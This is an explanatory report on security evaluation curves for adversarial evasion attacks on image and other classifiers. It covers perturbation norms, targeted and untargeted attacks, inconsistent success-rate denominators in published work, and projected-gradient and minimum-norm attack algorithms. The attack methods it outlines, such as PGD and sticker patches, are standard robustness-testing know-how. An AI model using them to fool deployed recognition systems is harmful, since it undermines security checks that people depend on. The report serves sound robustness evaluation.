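# Security evaluation curves for untargeted and targeted evasion attacks

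## What a security evaluation curve shows

A security evaluation curve is a graph of how well a classifier performs as an attacker is allowed to change its inputs more. The horizontal axis shows the attack strength, such as the largest change the attacker may make to an image. The vertical axis shows a measure of performance or error, often the percentage of inputs that the classifier still gets right. The curve starts at the ordinary test result, where the attacker may change nothing, and the rest of it shows how well the classifier withstands stronger attacks. Some papers call the same graph a robustness curve or a robustness-perturbation curve.

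A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, called classes. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it classifies most of a large set of examples correctly. A face recognition system might have one class for each person it can identify. CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that researchers use as a standard test, has ten classes, and the larger ImageNet has a thousand. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually scale these scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, if a system that identifies three people, A, B and C, gives a photograph of A the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it correctly outputs A.

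An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that a wrong class gets the highest score, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training itself. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, so this is the natural setting for a worst-case test. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the altered inputs on a substitute model, then uses them against the real one.

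### Measuring the size of a change

A meaningful test must limit how much the attacker can change an input. Otherwise, the attacker could replace the photograph of A with one of B, and B would be the correct answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of distance. Four measures are in common use, and they can give very different numbers for the same change.

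A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of four pixels, for example, is four brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If an attacker raises the first value by 0.03, lowers the third by 0.04 and leaves the other two alone, the list of changes is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 2 |
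| ℓ1 | the sizes of all changes, added up | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of squares | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 rows use the same formula, with p = 1 and p = 2. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives it for a list of changes v as ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the result approaches ℓ∞. The ℓ0 measure is a count of changes, and Carlini and Wagner's convention is to count a pixel in a colour image once if any of its three values change.

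The choice of norm determines what kind of tampering the test covers. According to *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning by Biggio and Roli (2017), an attacker under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit does best by changing nearly every pixel a little, which looks like a slight blur. An ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. A model can hold up well against one kind of change and badly against the other. As Carlini and Wagner concede, none of these norms exactly matches human eyesight, so the size of a change in the chosen norm is only a rough measure of how noticeable it is.

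The most common budget is ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change each colour value by at most eight of the 255 steps. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the reference budget for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, along with 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. For ImageNet, the corresponding budgets are 4/255, 3.0 and 40. These are conventions, and other fields choose differently. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255, with 8/255 only as a check that its conclusions still hold.

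Two curves with different norms on their horizontal axes cannot share a plot, because budgets in different norms cannot be converted into one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 uses exactly the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the same change measures about 1.7 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, several times the customary limits in those norms. Conversely, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out.

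Differences in units also cause mistakes. Carlini and Wagner report distances on the scale from 0 to 1, where turning a black pixel white is a change of 1.0; on the raw scale, the same change is 255. *Foolbox* (2017), the documentation of a software package for such tests, describes distances that avoid this problem by dividing by the permitted range. But two of them then average over all the values instead of adding them up, so the change in the table, with an ℓ1 size of 0.07, has a "mean absolute distance" of 0.0175.

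Outside images, attack strength may have a different natural unit. For a spam filter that checks only which words an email contains, attack strength can be the number of words the spammer adds or disguises, which is an ℓ0 budget.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An evasion attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any misclassification, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) give an example of each in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* A known terrorist who wants to get past a video surveillance system can use an untargeted attack, because being identified as anyone else is enough. Someone who wants to impersonate a specific user needs a targeted attack.

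If an alteration to the photograph of A shifts the three scores from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the system answers B. The attack has worked if A is on the run, but it has failed if A was trying to log in as C, even though the classifier is just as wrong. The same physical method can serve both aims. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either escape a face recognition system or pass for somebody else.

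Melis and colleagues draw both attacks for a classifier with three classes. The untargeted attack pushes the input towards the closest wrong class, while the targeted attack has to push it towards the chosen class, which may be further away. Both have to stay inside the same circle of permitted changes, so a budget large enough for the untargeted attack may be too small for the targeted one. This is why the two attacks need different quantities on the vertical axis. The untargeted curve usually shows accuracy, which falls as the budget grows. The targeted curve shows the share of inputs that end up in the chosen class, which should rise with the budget.

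"Targeted" has a different meaning in the older computer security taxonomy set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), where it describes which inputs are attacked. A targeted attack aims at a single input or a small set of them, while an "indiscriminate" attack can succeed with any of many inputs, such as any spam message that gets past the filter. The distinction does not depend on which wrong answer the classifier gives. The terrorist in the surveillance example wants one particular face misread, so the attack is targeted in the older sense but untargeted in the newer one.

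The second distinction, between causing any error and causing a particular one, mattered little in the older taxonomy because much of the work behind it concerned filters with two classes, where a misclassified spam message can only be labeled legitimate. With more classes, an attacker can also choose which wrong class to aim for. When researchers at the University of Cagliari extended their attacks from two classes to many, they gave this distinction its own terms. Melis and colleagues and Biggio and Roli call an attack "error-generic" if the attacker will accept any wrong class and "error-specific" if the attacker seeks a chosen class. Both papers explain in a footnote that they use these terms to avoid confusion with the older meaning of "targeted".

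Most other authors did not follow them. Carlini and Wagner use "targeted" and "untargeted" for the choice of class, as NIST does for evasion attacks, and this report uses the words that way from here on. The older sense is still in use, though. In the same NIST document, "targeted poisoning" means poisoning that aims at a few particular samples. A third use describes the attack's method. Scionis and colleagues include "targeted" runs in their tests, in which the search aims for a chosen class, but they count any misclassification found along the way as a success. Such an attack is untargeted in its goal. The meaning of a reported targeted success rate therefore depends on what the paper counted as success.

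### From a single score to a curve

Accuracy at a single attack budget isn't enough to compare classifiers, because their ranking can change with the budget. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a conceptual sketch of two hypothetical classifiers, C1 and C2. C2 is more accurate without an attack, so someone who looked only at the ordinary test result would choose it. As the attack grows stronger, C2 loses accuracy faster, the curves cross, and C1 becomes the better choice. The following figures are invented to give a numerical example.

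| Budget (ℓ∞) | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of C1 | 90% | 84% | 76% | 55% | 0% |
| Accuracy of C2 | 95% | 84% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A single test at 2/255 would rate the two classifiers equal, as would a test at 32/255, where the attacker can defeat both on every input. A test at 8/255 would put C1 far ahead but would not show that it is five points less accurate on unaltered inputs. All three results are correct, but which one matters depends on how much tampering the classifier will face in use, and the tester rarely knows that in advance.

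The idea comes from computer security. Ordinary testing assumes that the inputs a classifier meets in use will resemble the ones its designers collected, and a spammer breaks that assumption on purpose. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore proposed that designers simulate attacks before they deploy a system. The designer first writes down what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change, then derives the best attack under those assumptions, and then repeats the test while the attacker's power to make changes increases. (Anyone who goes back to the paper will meet "targeted" in its older sense.)

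Their spam experiment revealed differences between filters that an ordinary test would miss. They trained eight filters on 10,000 emails, combining two types of classifier with four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000. Each filter gives every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer knows the weights and, starting with the heaviest, disguises spam words and inserts legitimate ones, up to a set number of changes. Each filter's score reflects how much spam it catches while wrongly blocking no more than a tenth of legitimate mail. With no changes, as in an ordinary test, the eight filters scored almost the same, so a designer could have picked any of them. All eight scores fell to zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, but a logistic regression filter with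 the 20,000-word vocabulary stayed clearly ahead of the rest on the way down.

In that experiment the ordinary test was only uninformative, but in another from the same paper it could have misled a designer. The second experiment shows curves crossing in real data, as those of C1 and C2 do, though it tests poisoning rather than evasion and measures attack strength as the attacker's share of the training data. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a detector for malicious network traffic. The setting that did slightly better without an attack was already worse when about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. The other setting's performance barely changed until that share passed 30%. A designer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the wrong setting, unless no attacker could supply even 1% of the training data.

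Plots of this kind are somewhat older than the framework. Huang and colleagues had already plotted the share of legitimate email that a poisoned filter misclassified against the share of the training set the attacker controlled. The 2014 paper added a general procedure, and in the same year Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) applied it to one widely used family of classifiers in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. *Wild Patterns*, whose journal version appeared in 2018, extended the approach to deep neural networks and called the resulting plot a "security evaluation curve". By then, much of the research on neural networks focused on finding the smallest change that would fool a model. Biggio and Roli objected that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will make as large a change as the constraints allow. They argued that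 a full curve supports the claim that performance should drop by no more than δ as long as the change stays below ε. The reliability of that claim depends on the strength of the attack used to produce the curve, since a stronger attack might lower it.

In 2026, researchers were still arguing for whole curves. Scionis and colleagues write, "Robustness is a function, not a point." They complain that current benchmarks score models at a single, arbitrary budget even though guidelines have long recommended the full curve. Their argument is not new, and the paper's eight authors include all three who wrote the 2014 framework. But *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how attacks proceed step by step, also reports that robustness at one budget does not carry over to another, and treats this as an established observation. It attributes this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training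 and testing.

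## Defining accuracy under attack and target-class misclassification

When an attacker pushes an input towards a chosen class, the classifier may still output the correct class, or it may output the target class or some other wrong class. Every attacked input has exactly one of these three outcomes, so the shares of inputs with each outcome add up to one.

Target-class misclassification is measured only on inputs whose true class is not the target. If the target is C, a genuine photograph of C that the system identifies as C is both correct and in the target class, and it gives no information about the attack.

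Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 eligible inputs at a single budget. Before the attack, the classifier gets 950 right. After the attack, it still gets 400 of those 950 right, but it assigns 450 of the 1,000 inputs to the target class and the other 150 to other wrong classes.

| Metric | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | correct ÷ all inputs = 400/1,000 = 40% | How often is the classifier still right? |
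| Target-class rate | target ÷ eligible inputs = 450/1,000 = 45% | How often does the attacker get the chosen answer? |
| Target share of errors | target ÷ all errors = 450/600 = 75% | When the classifier is wrong, how often is it wrong in the way the attacker wanted? |
| Untargeted success rate | initially correct inputs that are now wrong ÷ initially correct inputs = 550/950 ≈ 58% | How often does the attack spoil a correct answer? |

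The target-class rate equals the error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors assigned to the target class, here 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. It therefore cannot exceed the error rate on the same attacked inputs.

Accuracy and the target-class rate are not interchangeable. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) defines targeted success as the share of all altered signs that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. It notes that a rate of 0 allows no conclusion about accuracy, which can also be 0. In one of its experiments, a camera moved towards printed stop signs that an attack had altered. Both versions of the attack had a targeted success rate of 0% against one network trained on US signs. The rate would be the same whether the network still recognised the stop signs or mistook them for something other than the attacker's target.

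Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, put black and white stickers on six real road signs, with 15 target classes for each, and photographed the 90 results. The classifier misclassified all 90 photographs and assigned 95.56% of them to the target class. From these two rates, a reader can calculate that 86 photographs were assigned to the target class, four to another wrong class and none to the correct class.

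Some papers run a targeted attack but plot only accuracy. Melis and colleagues do this for a robot's vision system, and Biggio and Roli reprint some of the curves. These curves show how much the attack lowers accuracy, but not how many errors were assigned to the chosen class. At an accuracy of 40%, the target-class rate could be from 0% to 60%. The direction of the axis also needs checking. Biggio and Roli's text describes a security evaluation curve as a plot of the evasion rate, which rises with attack strength, but their figure plots accuracy, which falls.

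The "untargeted success rate" counts any error as a success, even if the attack was targeted, as it was in the example and in Zhao and Stamm's work. An attack that seeks any error may cause more errors at the same budget, so the rate means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it.

### Inputs that were wrong before the attack

In the example, the classifier gets 60% of the inputs wrong under attack, but the untargeted success rate is 58%. The figures differ because the classifier already got 50 inputs wrong before the attack. These count as errors in the accuracy, but the success rate excludes them because the attack did not cause them. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, restricts its success rate to originally correct answers so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate it.

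The correction is small for an accurate classifier and large for a poor one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tests an ImageNet defence that classifies only 49.0% of unaltered images correctly. If every wrong answer counted as a success, an attack that changed nothing would have a 51% success rate against this defence.

A simple identity connects the two ways of counting. Let c be the clean accuracy, u the untargeted success rate and N the number of inputs. The classifier starts with cN correct answers, and the attack spoils a share u of them, which leaves cN(1 − u). Dividing by N gives

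accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate).

In the example this is 0.95 × (1 − 550/950) = 0.40. The identity converts one kind of result into the other. It also shows why models can't be ranked by success rate alone, since the same 58% rate lowers accuracy from 95% to 40% for one model and from 49% to about 21% for another.

The identity holds only if no input goes from wrong to right. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) state the identity in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* and meet this condition by attacking only the initially correct inputs and counting all others as errors. If the tester attacks every input, the attack may accidentally move some of the initially wrong ones into the correct class. If r is the share of initially wrong inputs corrected this way, the full formula is c(1 − u) + (1 − c)r.

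For instance, suppose the 400 correct answers consisted of 390 that survived the attack and ten that the attack had accidentally corrected. Accuracy would still be 40%, but the success rate would be 560/950, or 59%, and the short identity would give an accuracy of 39%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' rule is well justified in a worst-case test because the budget is an upper limit, so an attacker who finds that the classifier already gets an input wrong can leave it unchanged.

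Both numbers must also come from the same inputs. If a paper reports clean accuracy on the whole test set but attack results only on the eligible part, the identity may be slightly off, because the classifier's accuracy on the excluded class may differ from its accuracy on the rest.

### Different denominators in published work

Papers use "attack success rate" for several different fractions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper about attacks on generative AI systems, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. They liken ignoring this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

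The denominator can change even within one paper. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the initially correct inputs but targeted successes by all inputs. In the example, this gives an untargeted success rate of 58% and a targeted success rate of 45%. The attack sent 15% of all inputs to other wrong classes, but subtracting the two rates gives 13%.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a stricter denominator for targeted attacks. They exclude inputs that belong to the target class, as well as inputs already misclassified as that class, which need no attack. They note that such misclassifications are typically negligible for accurate classifiers. Dong and colleagues never choose an image's true class as its target, so their rate also excludes the first group, but it includes images already misclassified as the target class.

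Including inputs that already belong to the target class makes a bigger difference. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) tests systems that recognise a radio transmitter from its signal. It calculates untargeted and targeted success rates as shares of all test signals, and its formula for targeted attacks does not exclude signals from the target device. There are ten devices, so if each supplies equally many signals, about a tenth of the signals would count as successes before any attack.

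The study reports that 21.3% of inputs were misclassified as the target device at one attack strength, 71.6% at a higher one and about 98.9% at a much higher one. The word "misclassified" suggests that these figures exclude the target's own signals, but the formula suggests that they include them. If they do include them, and all of those signals were correctly recognised, the rates among signals from other devices are about 13%, 68% and 99%. This hardly changes the result for the strongest attack, but it could lower the result for the weakest by more than a third.

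The names for accuracy also vary. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for the HEART testing library, defines "robust" performance over all samples and "adversarial" performance over only those classified correctly before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for accuracy over all samples, which is "robust" accuracy in HEART's terms. The documentation also suggests measuring robustness by subtracting adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy, but the two have different denominators. If an attack changes none of a classifier's predictions and its clean accuracy is 95%, its adversarial accuracy is 100% and the difference is −5 percentage points.

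The following table applies these conventions to the example, assuming that ten of the 50 initially wrong inputs were already misclassified as the target class and remain so. For the radio study's targeted formula, it adds 100 inputs from the target class that the classifier still labels correctly.

| Reported quantity | Whose convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | Dong and colleagues | 450/1,000 | 45% |
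| Targeted success | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | 440/990 | 44% |
| Targeted success | *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* | 550/1,100 | 50% |
| Untargeted success | Dong and colleagues | 550/950 | 58% |
| Untargeted success | *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* | 600/1,000 | 60% |
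| "Adversarial accuracy" | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | 400/1,000 | 40% |
| "Adversarial accuracy" | HEART library | 400/950 | 42% |

Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some researchers don't require the original input to be correctly classified and accept any altered input that the model classifies differently from the original. Under that rule, an attack succeeds even if it changes a wrong prediction to the correct one.

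The attack success rate also depends on how it is averaged. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, uses the initially correct inputs as its denominator but computes the rate for each class and then averages these rates. If an attack fools 90 of 900 inputs in one class and 90 of 100 in another, the class average is 50%, while the rate over all 1,000 inputs is 18%. Both are valid, but the class average gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

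Transfer attacks involve two models, so there are more ways to choose the denominator. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only inputs that both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools the substitute. Suppose both models classify 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, the attack fools the substitute on 600 of these, and 300 of the 600 also fool the model under test. The transfer rate is 300/600, or 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 inputs would give 30%, but that figure also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works against the substitute. The paper rejects this version because it prevents accurate comparison between settings. The 50% would be wrong for a security evaluation curve, though, because it excludes every input on which the attack failed against the substitute.

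### Few errors and zero attack strength

The target share of errors is the least stable of the metrics because its denominator, the number of errors, may be very small at low attack strength. If a classifier makes four errors and one is in the target class, the share is 25%. One more error in the target class raises it to 40%. With the example's 600 errors, one more would raise the share only from 75% to 75.04%. The 95% margin around a share of 75% is about 3.5 percentage points with 600 errors and about 25 points with 12, so the left end of the curve can fluctuate by chance alone.

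The share can also fall while the attacker is doing better. Suppose that at a smaller budget the same 1,000 inputs had split into 900 correct, 80 in the target class and 20 in other wrong classes. The target-class rate would be 8% and the target share of errors 80%, compared with 45% and 75% at the larger budget. The stronger attack added 500 errors, of which 370, or 74%, went to the target class. The share falls because 74% is below the previous 80%. It measures how precisely the attack directs errors to the target class and shouldn't be used to measure the attack's success.

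At zero attack strength, accuracy equals the clean accuracy and the untargeted success rate is zero. The target-class rate starts at the share of eligible inputs that the classifier already mistakes for the target, which is usually close to zero. It is exactly zero if the tester drops those inputs, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do. If inputs from the target class remain in a balanced ten-class test, the rate starts near 10%, and a reader could mistake this for an attack that succeeds at zero strength.

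Even without an attack, some errors land in the target class by chance. If the tester picks each target at random from the wrong classes, the target share of errors starts at about 11% with ten classes (one in nine) and about 0.1% with a thousand. With a single fixed target, it may start much higher if the classifier often mistakes other classes for the target. The share is undefined when there are no errors, so the curve should have a gap there instead of a zero.

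### Systems that can decline to answer

Some classifiers can reject an input that looks unlike anything in their training data, which adds a fourth outcome. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes such a system and scores rejections differently with and without an attack. Without an attack, a rejection is an error because the input is genuine. When the budget is above zero, every input is an attack, so both rejecting it and assigning its true class count as correct. Subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy under attack gives the share of attacked inputs that still receive their true class.

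Suppose that, under attack, a system classifies 400 of 1,000 eligible inputs correctly, rejects 200, assigns 300 to the target class and assigns 100 to other wrong classes. If rejections count as correct, accuracy is 60%, and subtracting the 20% rejection rate leaves the 40% of inputs assigned to their true class. The target-class rate is 30%, because rejected inputs stay in its denominator as failed attacks. The target share of errors is 300/400, or 75%. Counting rejections as errors would lower accuracy to 40% and the target share to 50% for the same outputs.

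The switch in the rule can also make the curve jump at the start. The system in the 2019 paper rejects 10% of unaltered inputs. If it classified 88% correctly and 2% incorrectly, its accuracy at zero strength would be 88%. An attack too weak to change any decision would raise this to 98%, because the rejections would then count as correct.

*FADER* (2020), which presents a faster form of this defence, reports that accuracy rises at small budgets. It attributes the rise to slightly altered images ending up far from the training data, where the detectors reject them. That may well be right, but a change in the counting rule could produce some of the rise on its own. The paper helpfully plots the rejection rate in a separate panel under the accuracy. It is less clear about accuracy before the attack, because it lists clean accuracies of up to 98.9% for detectors set to reject 10% of unaltered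 inputs. If every rejection counted as an error, accuracy on the same inputs could not exceed 90%.

Whether a rejection should count as correct depends on the attacker's aim. A rejection stops an attacker who wants to log in as another user, but it may help one who only wants to keep a legitimate user from logging in. If a curve shows rejections separately, readers can apply whichever rule fits their case.

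### What a caption must state

A caption should give the number of inputs and the rule for choosing them, the clean accuracy on those inputs, and the denominator of every curve. It should name the attack behind each curve, since accuracy under a targeted attack and accuracy under an untargeted one are different measurements. It should also state how the tester picked the target classes, whether the rates are averages over classes or over all inputs, and how the tester counted rejected inputs and inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

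For the example, this description would be enough: "The curves show accuracy and target-class rate under one targeted attack, as shares of the same 1,000 test images. We drew each image's target at random from the classes other than its true class. Clean accuracy is 95%, and images misclassified without an attack count as errors at every budget. The classifier cannot reject inputs." A reader who sees 40% accuracy and a 45% target-class rate can work out that 400 images were classified correctly, 450 as their target class and 150 as some other wrong class. The reader can also work out that 75% of the errors were in the target class and that the attack caused errors on 550 of the 950 images originally classified correctly.

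## Setting up the untargeted and targeted attacks

To compute either curve, a tester has to search for the most damaging change within the budget. Melis and colleagues base both attacks on one quantity, the gap between the score of a chosen class k and the highest score among the other classes:

Ω(x) = fₖ(x) − max fₗ(x), where the maximum runs over every class l other than k.

Here x is the input and fₖ(x) is the classifier's score for class k. The gap is positive if the classifier outputs k and negative if it outputs another class. The two attacks differ in the choice of k and in the direction of the search, with x′ standing for the altered input:

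| Attack | Class k | Objective | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | the true class | make Ω(x′) as small as possible | d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub |
| Targeted | the target class | make Ω(x′) as large as possible | the same |

The first limit on the attack is the perturbation budget, and the second is a lower and upper bound for each input value. For an image, bounds of 0 and 255 keep each value within the valid brightness range. Setting both of a pixel's bounds to its original value prevents the attack from changing that pixel. Melis and colleagues suggest using such bounds to confine the changes to a patch that an attacker could print as a sticker. Biggio and Roli note that in malware detection, some features count instructions in the program, and the attacker may only increase these counts because the altered program must still function.

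In the face recognition example, the scores for A, B and C went from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The gap for A fell from 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to −0.05. The gap for C rose from −0.5 to −0.3 but stayed negative, because C's score has to exceed B's as well as A's.

Biggio and Roli state the same two problems with the sign reversed, so their untargeted attack maximises the gap. Combining the formula from one paper with the direction of optimisation from the other produces an attack that makes the classifier more certain of the right answer.

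Many attacks use a different objective, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Maximising it lowers that probability but doesn't ensure that any single wrong class overtakes it. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30% and the best wrong class 20%, so the classifier is still right. In the second, the true class has 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is higher for the first version (1.196 against 1.057), so maximising it favours the version that fails to fool the classifier. The true class's probability minus the best wrong class's is 0.10 for the first version and −0.23 for the second, so minimising this gap correctly favours the second.

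*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the gap was the most reliable single objective on average, but that cross-entropy worked better on some models. Attacks that alternated between the two objectives during a run were stronger than attacks that used either alone.

### The projected-gradient algorithm

No formula gives the best change for a neural network, so the attack searches for it in small steps. Melis and colleagues' algorithm needs the original input x₀, a step size η, a direction r (−1 for untargeted, +1 for targeted) and a small tolerance τ. (They write the tolerance as ε, which here means the budget.)

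1. Set x′ to the original input x₀.
2. Start a loop.
3. Store the current x′ as x. Compute the gradient ∇Ω(x), move to x + rη∇Ω(x), and project the result back inside the limits to get the new x′.
4. Leave the loop once a step changes Ω by no more than τ.
5. Return x′.

The gradient in step 3 gives the rate at which the gap grows as each input value increases. The gap widens fastest along the gradient and narrows fastest in the opposite direction. The projection replaces a point outside the limits with the nearest point inside them. Under an ℓ2 budget with no other limits, it shrinks the whole change until its length equals ε. Under ℓ∞, it reduces the change to each input value to at most ε in size.

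Suppose an input has two values, both 0.5. The gap for its true class is 0.2, and its gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. The attack is untargeted, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02. The first step changes the input by −0.02 × (3, −4) = (−0.06, 0.08), which has a length of 0.1. That is twice the budget, so the projection halves the change to (−0.03, 0.04). The input is now (0.47, 0.54), and the gap has fallen by 0.25 to −0.05, so the classifier is wrong. A second step lengthens the change in the same direction, but the projection brings the input back to the same point. The gap stays the same, so the loop ends.

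The loop continues after the classifier's first error for as long as it can raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli therefore call these "maximum-confidence" attacks.

The gradient is easy to obtain when every part of the system is differentiable. In the robot vision system that Melis and colleagues attacked, a network turns the image into 4,096 numbers and a separate classifier scores them. The chain rule gives the gradient for the whole system as the product of the gradients of these two parts. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so Melis and colleagues suggest approximating the tree with a differentiable substitute.

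Most later work calls this kind of search projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ budget, the usual version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount per step. The search often starts at a random point inside the budget, and the tester repeats it from several such points, in runs called restarts, and keeps the best result.

A fixed step size can make the search jump over good solutions if it is too large, or stall near its starting point if it is too small. To avoid this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD, which begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective or if the best result has stopped improving.

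Auto-PGD was compared with fixed-step PGD on 43 models. It lowered average accuracy under attack from 54.8% to 54.0% with cross-entropy as the objective, and from 50.4% to 49.5% with the score gap, relative to the fixed-step setting that most often did best. Changing the objective therefore lowered accuracy several times more than changing the step rule.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

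The attacks described so far are fixed-budget attacks, in which the tester sets ε and the attack does as much damage as it can within that limit. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier wrong, or that produces the target class, and returns one distance for each input.

Biggio and Roli favour fixed-budget attacks for security assessment and would keep minimum-norm attacks for studying a model's sensitivity. They argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and would rather make the classifier confidently wrong. As evidence, they cite Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences against minimal changes. High confidence also helps in a transfer attack, because an input that only just fools the substitute may not fool the real model. Biggio and Roli add that minimal changes support guarantees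 only against an average level of perturbation, not a worst case.

That last objection applies to papers that report only an average distance. Scionis and colleagues keep the distance for every input and plot the share of inputs whose distance exceeds each budget. If both searches were perfect, the two methods would give the same accuracy at every budget, because a change within ε can cause an error exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε. The argument from confidence is therefore weak for a white-box test of a deterministic model.

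It still applies where the outcome near the boundary between two classes is uncertain, as in transfer attacks or attacks on defences that add randomness to the classifier. Croce and Hein left a minimum-norm attack called FAB out of their tests of randomised defences because it returns inputs so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo the misclassification.

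The main recent argument for minimum-norm attacks is that they need fewer runs. One run covers all budgets, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every point on the curve. The strongest attack at one budget also may not be the strongest at another. In Liu and colleagues' tests on one CIFAR-10 model, their new attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD at 8/255 (58.8% against 57.3%) but a slightly lower one at 16/255 (92.6% against 92.9%). Results from different minimum-norm attacks are also easy to combine, because the tester can keep the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. Scionis and colleagues use these combined distances to measure how far each attack falls short of the best known result, a method they take from the earlier benchmark AttackBench.

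They also point out that further computation can only shorten the distances and therefore lower the curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without finishing the evaluation. However, this reasoning takes the established model's curve as given, and a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

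They compared combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's widely used set of fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, on 13 models that they had not used to choose the combinations. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. They had to draw AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines, which may account for some of the difference. At the customary ℓ∞ budget alone, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average under AutoAttack. Testers therefore have good reason to switch from AutoAttack if they need the whole curve, but little reason if they care about only one budget.

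### Choosing the target class

The choice of target can change the result of a targeted attack as much as the budget does. Suppose a face recognition system recognizes five people, A to E, and the smallest ℓ2 changes that make it classify a photograph of A as B, C, D and E are 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.0, respectively. E has the lowest score on the original photograph, and D is the administrator, whom an intruder would most like to impersonate. The table shows what a perfect attack would achieve with a budget of 1.0.

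| Target | What the target-class rate measures | Result for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class for each input | success against an arbitrary target, with some luck in the draw | 50% chance of success |
| All wrong classes, averaged | the same, without the luck | 2 of 4 succeed |
| Easiest wrong class | whether any wrong class is within reach | success |
| Hardest wrong class | whether every wrong class is within reach | failure |
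| Least likely class | success against a target that is probably hard | failure |
| Class that matters in the application | the risk of one particular abuse | failure for D |

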